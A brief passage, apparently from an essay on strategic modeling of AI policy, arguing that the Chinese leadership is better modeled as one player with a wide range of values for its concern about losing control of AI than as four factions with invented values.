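Evidence about factions is often missing where they might matter most. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what its members privately think about losing control of AI, so a modeler who split the leadership into four factions would have to invent four values of C. Treating the leadership as a single player with a wide range of possible values for C would make that ignorance much easier to see.
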